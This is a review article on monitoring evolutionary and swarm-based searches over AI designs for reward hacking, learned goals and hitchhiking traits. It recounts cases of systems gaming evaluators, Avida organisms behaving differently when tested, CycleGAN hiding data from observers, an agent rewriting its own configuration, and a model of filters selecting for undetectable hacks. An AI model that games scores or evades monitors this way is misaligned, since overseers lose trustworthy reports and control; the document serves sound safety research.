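# Monitoring population-based search over AI designs for unintended objectives

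## How population-based search finds AI designs and where an unplanned objective can enter

Population-based search is a family of methods for designing AI systems by trial and selection. A program generates many designs, scores each one, keeps or copies those that score well, and makes new designs by changing them. Some of these methods imitate biological evolution, and others imitate the movement of a flock. Engineers use them when nobody can write down a good design directly but a computer can test one. The score only approximates what the engineers want, and the search builds on whatever raises it. A change that exploits a flaw in the scoring program can therefore spread through many designs in the same way as a real improvement, and so can a property that happens to accompany success. Monitoring a search means taking measurements while it runs that could reveal these exploits and properties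 in time to intervene.

A candidate is one design under test, and the population is the set of candidates in the search at one time. Fitness is the score that decides which candidates the search keeps or copies, and the evaluator is the program, test set or judge that computes this score. A candidate's lineage is the chain of ancestors that leads to it. The intended objective is what the designers want candidates to do. An unintended objective is a goal that no designer specified. The search may in effect optimize for such a goal, or a candidate may itself have one.

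### The common loop

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop that recent algorithm discovery systems share. The system selects a parent from its stored programs based on score. It then builds a prompt from the parent's source code, a description of the problem and instructions for improvement. A language model proposes a change to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program and computes its fitness, and a database stores both for the next selection. A search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Except for using a language model instead of random edits, this is the same process of generating, scoring, selecting and varying programs that evolutionary computation has used for decades.

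The loop can search over almost anything that a computer can represent and test. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched over architectures, the pattern of operations and connections in a neural network. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, searched over the weights of language models. Other searches vary training settings such as the learning rate, or the reward function from which an agent learns. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches over whole codebases. A newer target is the harness, the code around a language model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, control flow and checks. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide methods for agent self-improvement into those that update the model's parameters and those that update the harness.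 Updating the harness is typically faster and easier to undo.

The choice of target also determines how much a candidate can interfere with its own evaluation. A pattern of convolution layers cannot edit the file that holds its score, but a program on the same machine might be able to, and an agent with web access can search for the answers. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rewrite agent harnesses, the searching model may read past runs, expected answers and validation scores because it needs them to diagnose failures. It may write only to the harness and a workbench, so it cannot change the scorers or the rules for adding up scores.

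### Tournaments and the speed of takeover

The search by Real and colleagues is a simple example of an evolutionary algorithm with tournament selection. It starts with 100 trained networks of random architecture. In each cycle, the algorithm draws 25 networks from the population at random and picks the most accurate as the parent. It copies the parent's architecture and makes one random change, such as replacing an operation or reconnecting an input. It trains the resulting child, measures its accuracy on images set aside for validation, and adds it to the population. Then it removes the oldest network. One run trained 20,000 networks and took about a week on 450 graphics processors.

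The size of the draw controls how greedy the search is. With a draw of one, every network has the same chance of becoming a parent, and the search is close to random. The removal rule controls how long a mistake lasts. The usual rule discards the worst network in the draw, and Real and colleagues suspected that this lets a network with one lucky training run survive for the whole experiment and fill the population with its children. If the search removes the oldest network instead, an architecture persists only if its descendants also train well. *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) removes no networks, to keep architectures diverse. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) uses age-based removal and describes how to seed the first population with designs already known to work.

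*Hitting times of local and global optima in genetic algorithms* (2016) gives the basic quantity for estimating how fast one type of candidate can crowd out the rest. If a tournament makes k draws from λ candidates, it picks the best one with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/λ)^k. This bound is 22% with the settings Real and colleagues used, so the best network should produce about 22 of the next 100 children on average, unless a better one appears.

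Suppose that tournaments of size 5 refill the whole population each generation, that children are exact copies, and that one type scores higher than everything else. That type loses a tournament only if all five draws miss it, so if its share is p, its share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − p)^5. If it starts as one candidate in 1,000, its share grows over five generations from 0.1% to 0.5%, 2.5%, 11.8%, 46.5% and 95.6%. If audits took place every ten generations, the first would come five generations after the type had become dominant, when there would be almost nothing else left to breed from. An auditor who drew 20 candidates at random in generation three would have a 92% chance of drawing at least one of that type, while most of the population was still free of it.

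The example exaggerates in some respects, because mutation spoils copies and a smaller tournament slows the process. With size 2, the same climb takes twelve generations. The general pattern is still well established. Researchers use takeover time as a standard measure of selection pressure. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines it as the time the best solution needs to fill the population when selection alone acts. For searches that add one child at a time to a population of μ, *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) gives an expected takeover time on the order of μ log μ steps. A search makes progress partly through convergence, the narrowing of a population toward similar candidates, so takeover is not a fault in itself. But a trick that fools the evaluator spreads by the same arithmetic as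 a better algorithm.

### Swarms and archives

Particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart introduced in 1995, involves no births or deaths. Each candidate is a particle with a position x, which is the list of numbers under search, and a velocity v. It keeps a record of the best position it has found, p, and the whole swarm shares a record of the best position that any particle has found, g. In the standard form, which *A fast converging particle swarm optimization through targeted, position-mutated, elitism (PSO-TPME)* (2022) sets out, every particle repeats two updates:

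v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

The first term carries over part of the old velocity, the second pulls the particle back toward its own best position p, and the third pulls it toward the swarm's best position g. The factors r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2018) reports that if the inertia weight w is 1 or above, velocities grow until the swarm disperses. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2007) reports that too strong a pull toward p leaves particles wandering alone, while too strong a pull toward g makes the swarm settle early on a mediocre solution.

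Feng and colleagues apply this to language models. Each particle is a fine-tuned version of the same model, and its position is either a full set of weights or a small add-on to them. They start with ten particles and blend pairs to bring the total to twenty. They add a fourth term that pushes particles away from the worst position found. They also start each particle moving toward another particle chosen at random, because starting toward the global best could make the swarm collapse into it.

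A swarm converges as its particles move closer to g, the best position found so far, rather than by one design taking a larger share of the population. If the update rule is reduced to its last term with c₂ = 1, the expected distance to g halves at every step and falls to about a thousandth of its initial value after ten steps. Inertia and personal bests slow this down considerably, but a trick that fools the evaluator still doesn't have to reproduce to spread, as it would in a tournament. Once one particle lands on the trick, its position becomes g, and every other particle's next step bends toward it.

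An archive stores past candidates, including weak ones, that the search can use as new parents. The best-known method that uses one is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) proposed it because ordinary searches tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions and then stall. The user first picks some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their range into a grid of cells. The algorithm generates random candidates, measures each one's features and fitness, and keeps the fittest in every cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, creates a child by varying the candidate there, and measures the child. The child goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or its current candidate is less fit.

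A slow robot thus survives as long as it is the fastest of its height and weight, and it is as likely to become a parent as the fastest robot overall. Keeping such candidates can help because a design that scores poorly may be a few changes away from one that scores well in another cell. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive for this reason.

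An archive slows a takeover but does not rule it out. Suppose an archive has 1,000 full cells, each child lands in a random cell, and any design that uses a trick beats any that doesn't. The trick's share then passes 95% after roughly 10,000 children, compared with 5,000 in the tournament example with a population of 1,000. Children that resemble their parents tend to land in nearby cells, which slows the spread further. However, an archive can also preserve old carriers of the trick. Deleting the current leaders does little good if one of these carriers remains in a neglected cell and can become a parent a month later.

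Many systems that evolve programs also use islands, which are separate populations that exchange their top scorers at intervals. Ishibashi and colleagues explain that islands are again meant to stop an early leader from taking over the whole search. The exchanges also spread tricks found on one island to the others.

### What language models changed

Random edits to a program nearly always break it. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted up to five bugs in a small function that computes the parity of four bits, then tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on code changes from GitHub, could fix all five in one step by making coordinated changes, as a programmer would.

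Using language models to mutate programs made it practical to search in ordinary programming languages. It also changed the kinds of variation produced, because a model's edits reflect patterns in its training data, while random edits are biased only by the rule that generates them. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, isolated this effect by switching selection off. They had a model mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, using 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for classical random mutation under the same conditions.

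The size of the effect varies widely. With one prompt that asked for exploratory changes, the search kept finding new programs to the end. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 structures in one chain, where Claude Sonnet 4 reached as few as one. The comparison between models uses single chains, and the experiment used one small programming language for steering agents around a grid. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to other settings, but the direction of the effect probably will. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) cites four other studies from the same year that report narrowing in language model search, on tasks from group brainstorming to code for graphics processors.

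### Three routes to an unintended objective

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the experimenter intends, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Mismatches can arise between the experimenter's intent and the reward, or between the reward and the agents' goals.

A gap between the experimenter's intention and the reward leads to reward hacking, in which candidates raise the measured score without achieving the intended objective. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in language models, uses much the same definition, and writers on program search often call it "evaluation hacking". Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, recounts a classic case. Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures that could walk, so he rewarded forward motion, but evolution produced tall, rigid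 bodies that fell over forwards. Lehman distinguishes reward hacking from a negative side effect, where the candidate achieves the goal but causes harm along the way, such as breaking a vase. He also suspects that the literature understates the problem, because researchers patch the fitness function, run the search again and publish only the version that worked. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents in a population, making further search nearly meaningless.

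An unplanned objective can also enter when a candidate acquires a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the standard argument. When training or search produces a system that weighs actions against an internal objective, selection has acted only on the system's behaviour, not on that objective. Two candidates with different objectives therefore get the same score if they act alike in every test. Ecoffet and colleagues give humans as the example. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and people ended up with hunger, which served that end until food became plentiful. The argument shows that selection leaves room for such goals, but not how often they arise. It applies only to candidates complex enough to pursue a goal, which a layout of convolution layers is not.

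The remaining route is trait hitchhiking, which requires neither a faulty evaluator nor a candidate with goals. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the term for a property that the reward does not target but that becomes more or less common because it is correlated with what the reward does target. They study the reinforcement learning of language models, treating the set of answers a model might give as the population, and find that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes the process. Unlike a reward hack, a hitchhiking trait may contribute nothing to the score. Real and colleagues suspected something similar in their own search. Their evolved networks needed less computation than those from a rival method of similar accuracy, although they had not rewarded low computation. They speculated that this happened because many machines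 trained networks in parallel and a network that finished early could reproduce sooner, but they left the test to others.

### What a monitor can measure

The score is the easiest thing to monitor, and it helps mainly in detecting reward hacking. A sudden jump or a value beyond a known limit is worth investigating. A held-out test is better because it consists of tasks that neither the candidates nor the selection rule can use during the search. If fitness climbs and the held-out result does not, the evaluator is probably flawed. The score does not reveal that a candidate has its own goal as long as the candidate behaves in the tests as the designers expect. It also does not reveal a hitchhiking trait, because the score is rising for a legitimate reason.

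Code can reveal a hack directly, such as a hard-coded answer or a line that reads the scoring file. Ishibashi and colleagues have a second agent read each program after evaluation and bar suspected hacks from becoming parents, before their descendants can take over the population. This check works for programs and harnesses but not for network weights, because a goal that a network has learned is not written there as readable text.

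The remaining option is to measure behaviour on tasks that do not count toward fitness. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking untargeted properties throughout training. This is the natural defence against hitchhiking, but somebody has to think of the property first. A candidate's own goal shows up only in situations where it and the intended objective call for different actions. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) also note in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that a test of alignment at one moment becomes outdated as the system keeps evolving. Once the search discards candidates that fail a behavioural test, that test becomes part of the evaluator, and candidates that merely learn to pass it will spread.

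Lineage records show where a trait first appeared and whether its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals. They also make possible an experiment proposed by Ecoffet and colleagues, in which a search runs for a while and is then forked into copies with different random seeds. A trait that appears in every fork is probably related to what the evaluator rewards, while one that appears in a single fork looks more like an accident of ancestry. This comparison works only if the search is forked before the trait appears. Particles in a swarm have no parents, so the nearest equivalent to a lineage record is a log of which particle supplied the global best at each step. Some designers also use lineage to guide the search. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a search that chooses a lineage and then a parent within it, giving extra weight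 to less common lineages so that no family takes over early.

Falling diversity is the earliest general warning of a takeover, but it doesn't show whether the takeover is good or bad. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures diversity by representing each candidate as a point in a semantic space and computing the entropy of those points, which falls as candidates cluster. Comparing only the text of programs can miss a loss of diversity, since a hundred programs with different text can share one idea. When a language model does the mutating, selection may not be the cause of falling diversity, because Gurkan and colleagues saw the same narrowing without selection. They suggest running chains of mutations without selection before a search, to find prompts that keep the model exploring. These chains would also give a monitor a baseline for how much diversity loss to expect from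 the model's tendencies alone.

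## Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested

Avida is a computer system for studying evolution in which the candidates are short programs, called digital organisms, that copy themselves. Copying errors cause mutations, and organisms that replicate faster leave more descendants. Avida also feeds the organisms numbers, and those that perform certain calculations on the numbers get to run their code faster and so replicate sooner. Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, once tried to switch off such improvements in replication speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes what happened.

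Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms benefit from performing calculations, which speeds up their replication, and from having code that mutations seldom damage. To study this robustness by itself, he tried to stop replication from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population.

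Replication rates held steady at first and then started to rise. Ofria realized that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs had taken over the population. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate at all, but in the main environment they replicated faster than their ancestors. An earlier account in Discover (2005) says instead that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. Either behaviour would get past a filter that deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

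Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms that spread now used the random inputs to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test and surviving. The system tested only mutants, so a survivor's exact copies weren't tested unless they mutated. Because faster replication compounds, a lineage that replicates 10% faster than its rivals makes up for a one-time loss of half its members in eight generations.

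Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues don't explain why this worked when the isolated test had failed. It was probably because an organism could now escape deletion only by actually replicating no faster than its ancestors, as Ofria wanted.

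Ofria summed up the organisms' response for Discover as "Let's play dead", but they didn't need foresight or any notion of a test. For example, two mutants might gain the same rewarded calculation. One performs it on every input, so it looks fast in the test and the system deletes it. The other also carries a few instructions that happen to halt it on the test's inputs, so it survives and its offspring inherit those instructions. The mutations were random, but the test determined which mutants survived. Ofria had meant it to hold evolution still, but it added another selection pressure.

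### Selection against a monitor

A small model shows how quickly this can happen. It starts with 900 honest candidates of fitness 1, 90 detectable hacks of fitness 2 and 10 undetectable hacks of fitness 2. In each generation, every candidate leaves a number of copies equal to its fitness, and a filter then removes 95% of the detectable hacks. Each removal counts as an alarm. The population can grow without limit because only the proportions matter.

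| Generation | Alarms | Honest | Detectable hacks | Undetectable hacks | Undetectable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 171 | 900 | 9 | 20 | 2% |
| 2 | 17 | 900 | 1 | 40 | 4% |
| 3 | 2 | 900 | 0 | 80 | 8% |
| 4 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 160 | 15% |
| 5 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 320 | 26% |
| 6 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 640 | 42% |
| 7 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 1,280 | 59% |

By the fourth generation the alarms have almost stopped, and by the seventh the undetectable hacks outnumber the honest candidates. Without any filter, hacks would have outnumbered the honest candidates in generation four, so the filter delayed this by three generations. If H is the starting number of honest candidates, U the number of undetectable hacks and s the fitness of a hack, the two groups are equal in size after ln(H/U) / ln(s) generations, which is 6.5 here. Starting with one undetectable hack instead of ten would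 add only 3.3 generations.

The alarm record does not distinguish this outcome from a good one. Without the ten undetectable hacks, there would still have been 171 alarms, then 17, then 2, then none. The average score does differ. It dips to 1.03 in the first generation as the filter removes the obvious hacks, then climbs to 1.59 by the seventh, whereas without undetectable hacks it would have settled at 1. In a real search, honest candidates improve too, so a rising score alone does not show that undetectable hacks are spreading.

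The model assumes that undetectable hacks are present from the start and lose no fitness by being undetectable. A filter can succeed if either assumption is false. With no undetectable hacks, the detectable ones double and then lose 95%, so each generation is a tenth the size of the last. Any detection rate above 50% makes a hack of fitness 2 decline. Fitter hacks require a higher rate, and one of fitness 30 would grow by 50% each generation despite a 95% filter.

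If evading the filter cancels most of the hack's gain, leaving a fitness of 1.1, the undetectable type needs 48 generations to overtake the honest one. If it cancels the whole gain, the type never spreads. Ofria probably achieved this in the end, since avoiding deletion now meant giving up faster replication. Undetectable variants may also be too rare to turn up. If one child in a million is such a variant, a search that makes 1,000 children in each of 200 generations has about an 18% chance of producing any.

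Designers can also hide the check from the candidates, though this is harder when the candidates are agents that modify their own code. Or they can leave the check's result out of selection, so that passing it brings no advantage.

### Other causes in the same collection, and in its sequel

Most of the failures that Lehman and colleagues collected involved no test for misbehaviour. Some came from programs that could interfere with their own scoring. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and rewards candidates for passing tests. In one set of experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave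 every candidate full marks when there was nothing to compare their output with. Candidates could therefore get false perfect scores without inheriting anything from the one that deleted the files. A lineage record could have helped, because unrelated families reaching a perfect score at the same moment suggest a change in the evaluator.

Another failure came from a pattern that the researchers had left in the task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and did not use most of their sensory inputs. The clue was that these designs were too simple for the task they seemed to perform. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network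 could do well by reversing its response after each reward. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order. The predictable order was a flaw similar to Ofria's fixed test inputs.

Programs can bloat even when the evaluator has no flaw. In early experiments that evolved computer programs, the programs kept growing and filled up with code that did nothing. Most changes to working code are harmful. When a program has a lot of idle code, a random change is more likely to be harmless, so the program's offspring more often keep its score. Idle code therefore spread without improving any program's score, and it greatly slowed the search. In a related experiment, the mutation rate could also evolve, and selection drove it to zero. That protected the candidates in the short run but prevented them from adapting later. In both cases, a held-out accuracy test would have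 missed the cause, but a record of program size or mutation rate would have shown it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection, presents 26 more anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. Most come from outside evolutionary search, and many involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The same causes recur. An agent learning to play the video game *Pokémon Red* was rewarded whenever the screen looked new, and it stayed in a corner of the first town where animated water and flowers kept changing the picture. As with the alternating food, an unnoticed feature of the environment gave the agent an easier way to score. The developer fixed the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

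Several of the newer cases are closer to Avida because what a judge sees differs from what is there. In one, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Another case involved CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Training rewarded the system for producing maps that looked real to a second network and for accurately recovering the original photographs. A map has no room for every detail of a photograph, so the system encoded the missing details in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. This resembled the undetectable hack in the model, but it arose from repeatedly adjusting one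 system toward a higher score, without a population of competing candidates.

A third case involved PAIRED, a training method in which an adversary sets challenges for two agents and is rewarded when one outperforms the other. When researchers tried it on a simulated robot, the adversary seemed to apply stronger forces to the agent that was meant to do worse. The researchers never established how it distinguished the two. In Avida, Ofria could find the cue because the test inputs were fixed and visible.

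Fixing one weakness often exposed another, as it had for Ofria. In one case from the 2018 collection, Peter Krcah rewarded virtual creatures for the height of their centre of gravity, hoping they would jump, but sometimes got tall towers that stood still. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures on long poles that kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they fell over. In the sequel, agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemies whose shields regrew, so they let the shields recover and attacked again. After the researchers fixed that, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

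### What anecdotes can establish

Ofria's well-documented experience shows how a trait can persist in a population even when organisms that fail an isolated test for it are deleted. It does not show how often such filters fail, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody knows how many searches ran without incident.

Selective reporting biases the record of these failures. As Lehman noted, failures that researchers patch often go unpublished. A call for surprising stories also attracts the most striking exploits and probably misses dull ones, such as a slow drift toward the quirks of a test set. The most serious gap for anyone who designs monitors is that people can only report failures they noticed. In the model above, researchers could report the 171 hacks caught in the first generation but not the 1,280 that go uncaught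 in the seventh.

The two collections are also not independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both. The 2026 collection mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers build a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. That keeps the focus on surprises from ordinary research, but staged tests at least have a known number of trials. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprises, but acknowledge that the answers would still be self-reports. A log of every run in a laboratory, including the uneventful ones, would be a better basis for estimating how often surprises occur.

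### Proposals for safer search

In his 2019 chapter, Lehman applies five standard problems from AI safety to evolutionary computation: harmful side effects, reward hacking, the effort good oversight takes, dangerous exploration, and situations that differ from those in training. He most often proposes interactive evolution, in which people help choose the parents, as a remedy. He argues that many of the problems arise because people exercise judgement only when setting up the search. People soon tire of rating candidates, so he suggests training a model to predict their ratings and asking them only about the cases where their judgement is most useful. The robot hand shows a limit of this approach, because a model trained on human ratings will also miss whatever the raters cannot see. Lehman raises the same worry with the example of a cleaning robot that hides mess under a rug to please someone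 who only glances at the room.

He also calls for test problems in which harm is possible. Simulated robots usually move through bare rooms with nothing to break, so he proposes adding deep holes and fragile objects. He recommends held-out environments too, and searches that seek diversity, such as MAP-Elites, could generate many of them. Testing in held-out environments would probably have revealed Ofria's first problem, since organisms that halted on one set of inputs would have replicated quickly on others.

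A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote about open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things instead of reaching one fixed goal. Its designer influences the products only indirectly, by setting the conditions for the whole system, much as a regulator influences an economy. They propose forking a search into parallel runs and creating benchmarks that measure control. One benchmark would require MAP-Elites to find high-scoring candidates for a list of wanted cells without ever finding one for a forbidden cell. Another would train agents in a crude simulator and move them to a more accurate one, which would be a convenient stand-in for the real world. They also want automatic ways to interpret evolved agents, because a search might produce architectures too unfamiliar for people to analyse by hand. They make few confident recommendations because, they say, the problem is complex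 and little studied.

Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether a departure from the search's incentives is always bad. Humans pursue justice and art even though this somewhat reduces how much they reproduce, and few would want evolution to have prevented that. This is a fair objection to treating every unintended goal as a defect, but monitoring is just as necessary, because people still have to find out what the new goal is before deciding whether to welcome it.

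By 2024 advocates of open-ended AI had taken up these concerns. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats solving the safety problems as one of the minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) develop the concerns most fully in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a revised and retitled version of *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They write mainly about agents built on language models, and they define safety as a property over time. An output counts as acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what an observer knows then, is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails if an earlier output falls below ε and a later one exceeds it. The definition does not include an estimate of how often this happens.

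Sheth and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change as the system does. Monitors that need little compute would screen every output and pass doubtful cases to more capable overseers. They also suggest complexity budgets, which limit how much can change from one output to the next, and overseers that evolve alongside the system they monitor.

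The Avida case and the model give some reason for caution about these last two ideas. A complexity budget gives overseers time to keep up with elaborate designs, but a hack can be simpler than a correct solution. When GenProg was used to repair a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because nothing in it was out of order. An evolving overseer may learn to catch hacks that were previously undetectable, but if its verdicts decide which candidates survive, every update also favours the hacks that the new version still misses. The overseer would have to improve faster than the search produces new ways around it, and Sheth and colleagues do not test experimentally whether it can.

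They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety unavoidably makes the third worse. This seems too strong while an evaluator still has errors that are easy to fix. In the GenProg cases, researchers corrected the scoring or banned certain behaviours, and the search then produced programs that actually worked.

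## Searches that evolve the agents' own reward signals

In the Avida and GenProg cases, people wrote the score, even if they got it wrong. Some searches also evolve the reward from which each candidate learns. Reinforcement learning changes a candidate's behaviour during its lifetime to collect more of that reward, while selection across the population keeps the candidates with the highest fitness, along with the rewards they learned from. The designers still choose how fitness is measured, but nobody writes the objective that each candidate learns to satisfy.

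### Inherited values in a small world

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated organisms lived among food plants and predators, and each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the organism's situation was, and the action network chose the next move. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, but the action network could learn. The organism became more likely to repeat moves that raised the score and less likely to repeat moves that lowered it.

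Nothing in the simulation checked whether an evaluation network was right. An organism that inherited a liking for predators would learn to approach them and probably die. With only this indirect pressure, learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

To find out which inherited values mattered, Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit and compared how fast different genes changed. Mutation affects all genes equally, but selection removes harmful mutations, so a gene that matters changes more slowly than one with no function. Early in the run, the genes that determined how organisms evaluated plants were among those that changed slowly. Later, the genes for inborn behaviour toward plants changed more slowly. The organisms first had to like food to learn to approach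 it, but their descendants approached it from birth. Biologists call this replacement of learned behaviour by inborn behaviour the Baldwin effect.

The Baldwin effect, in which evolution makes learned behavior inborn, can hide a faulty reward signal. Once organisms approach food from birth, one whose evaluation network misjudges food can still eat well, at least until learning undoes the inborn habit. Selection on the evaluation network therefore weakens, and its values can drift while survival looks normal. Comparing genes can reveal that selection has stopped maintaining a value, even though the number of survivors doesn't show it.

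### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

It might seem that the ideal evolved reward would simply be fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a search can find something better. They define the optimal reward for a given learner as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime of learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over the environments the learner might live in. A reward that copies fitness is one of the options, so the best reward never does worse than that one. It does better when it makes up for a limitation of the learner, such as a short life or poor exploration.

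In one experiment, an agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid with barriers and two boxes in the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step right after opening the box. An open box closed again with a probability of 10% per step. Each meal added one to fitness and left the agent satiated for one step. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned values to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. These were the best ones when food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps:

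| State | Best reward based on fitness | Best reward overall |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | −0.005 | 0.2 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | −0.005 | 0.1 |
| Hungry, neither box just opened | −0.005 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

The best reward overall gives the agent 0.9 for opening a box and eating from it if the other box is open, and 0.4 if the other box is closed, although either meal adds exactly one to fitness. The agent learned to run back and forth and eat from both boxes. This works because the trip takes fewer than ten steps on average, while an open box takes an average of ten steps to close. Agents that learned from the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

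In a second version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The best reward function gave −0.01 for opening a box while hungry and −0.05 for other hungry states. This small difference led the agent to practise on empty boxes for the first 10,000 steps, so it was ready when the food appeared.

Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. Rewarding box-opening helps only up to a point, and it is hard to find that point without running the learner. A monitor that flagged every reward for something other than eating would have flagged the best reward along with the bad ones. The best reward also depends on the environments. Every environment in this experiment kept its food in boxes, and if the food had been elsewhere, the agent would still have earned reward for opening boxes.

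### Population-based training

Trying every reward function is feasible on a small grid but not with large neural networks. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, introduced a method that needs less computation. Many networks train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate, and the system periodically compares their performance. In one version, the system replaces the weights and settings of a network in the bottom 20% with those of a random network in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training. The search adjusts the settings during a single round of training.

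The score that decides which network copies which can differ from the objective that the networks train on. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a true score of 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when a and b are both zero. Two workers start at a = b = 0.9 and train on faulty versions of the score, one ignoring b and the other ignoring a. Alone, each worker brings one number to zero and gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of training, they reach the maximum without either training objective having to match the true score. When the search also changes rewards, an auditor who reads only the final reward may therefore learn little about how the agent became good.

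The method worked well on a range of tasks. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, it averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search using the same number of networks. Part of the gain came because when one agent happened to explore well, others soon copied its weights.

Two of the experiments also included a check on the selection score. The machine translation search selected networks by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. BLEU rose by 0.52 on the sentences used for selection and by 0.35 on a separate test set, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. For image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues selected with a score computed by one classifier and reported the same kind of score computed by another, to avoid overfitting to the reported score. The selection score rose from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported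 score from 6.45 to 6.89. This suggests that the search did not merely exploit the first classifier, although a flaw in the scoring formula itself could have raised both scores.

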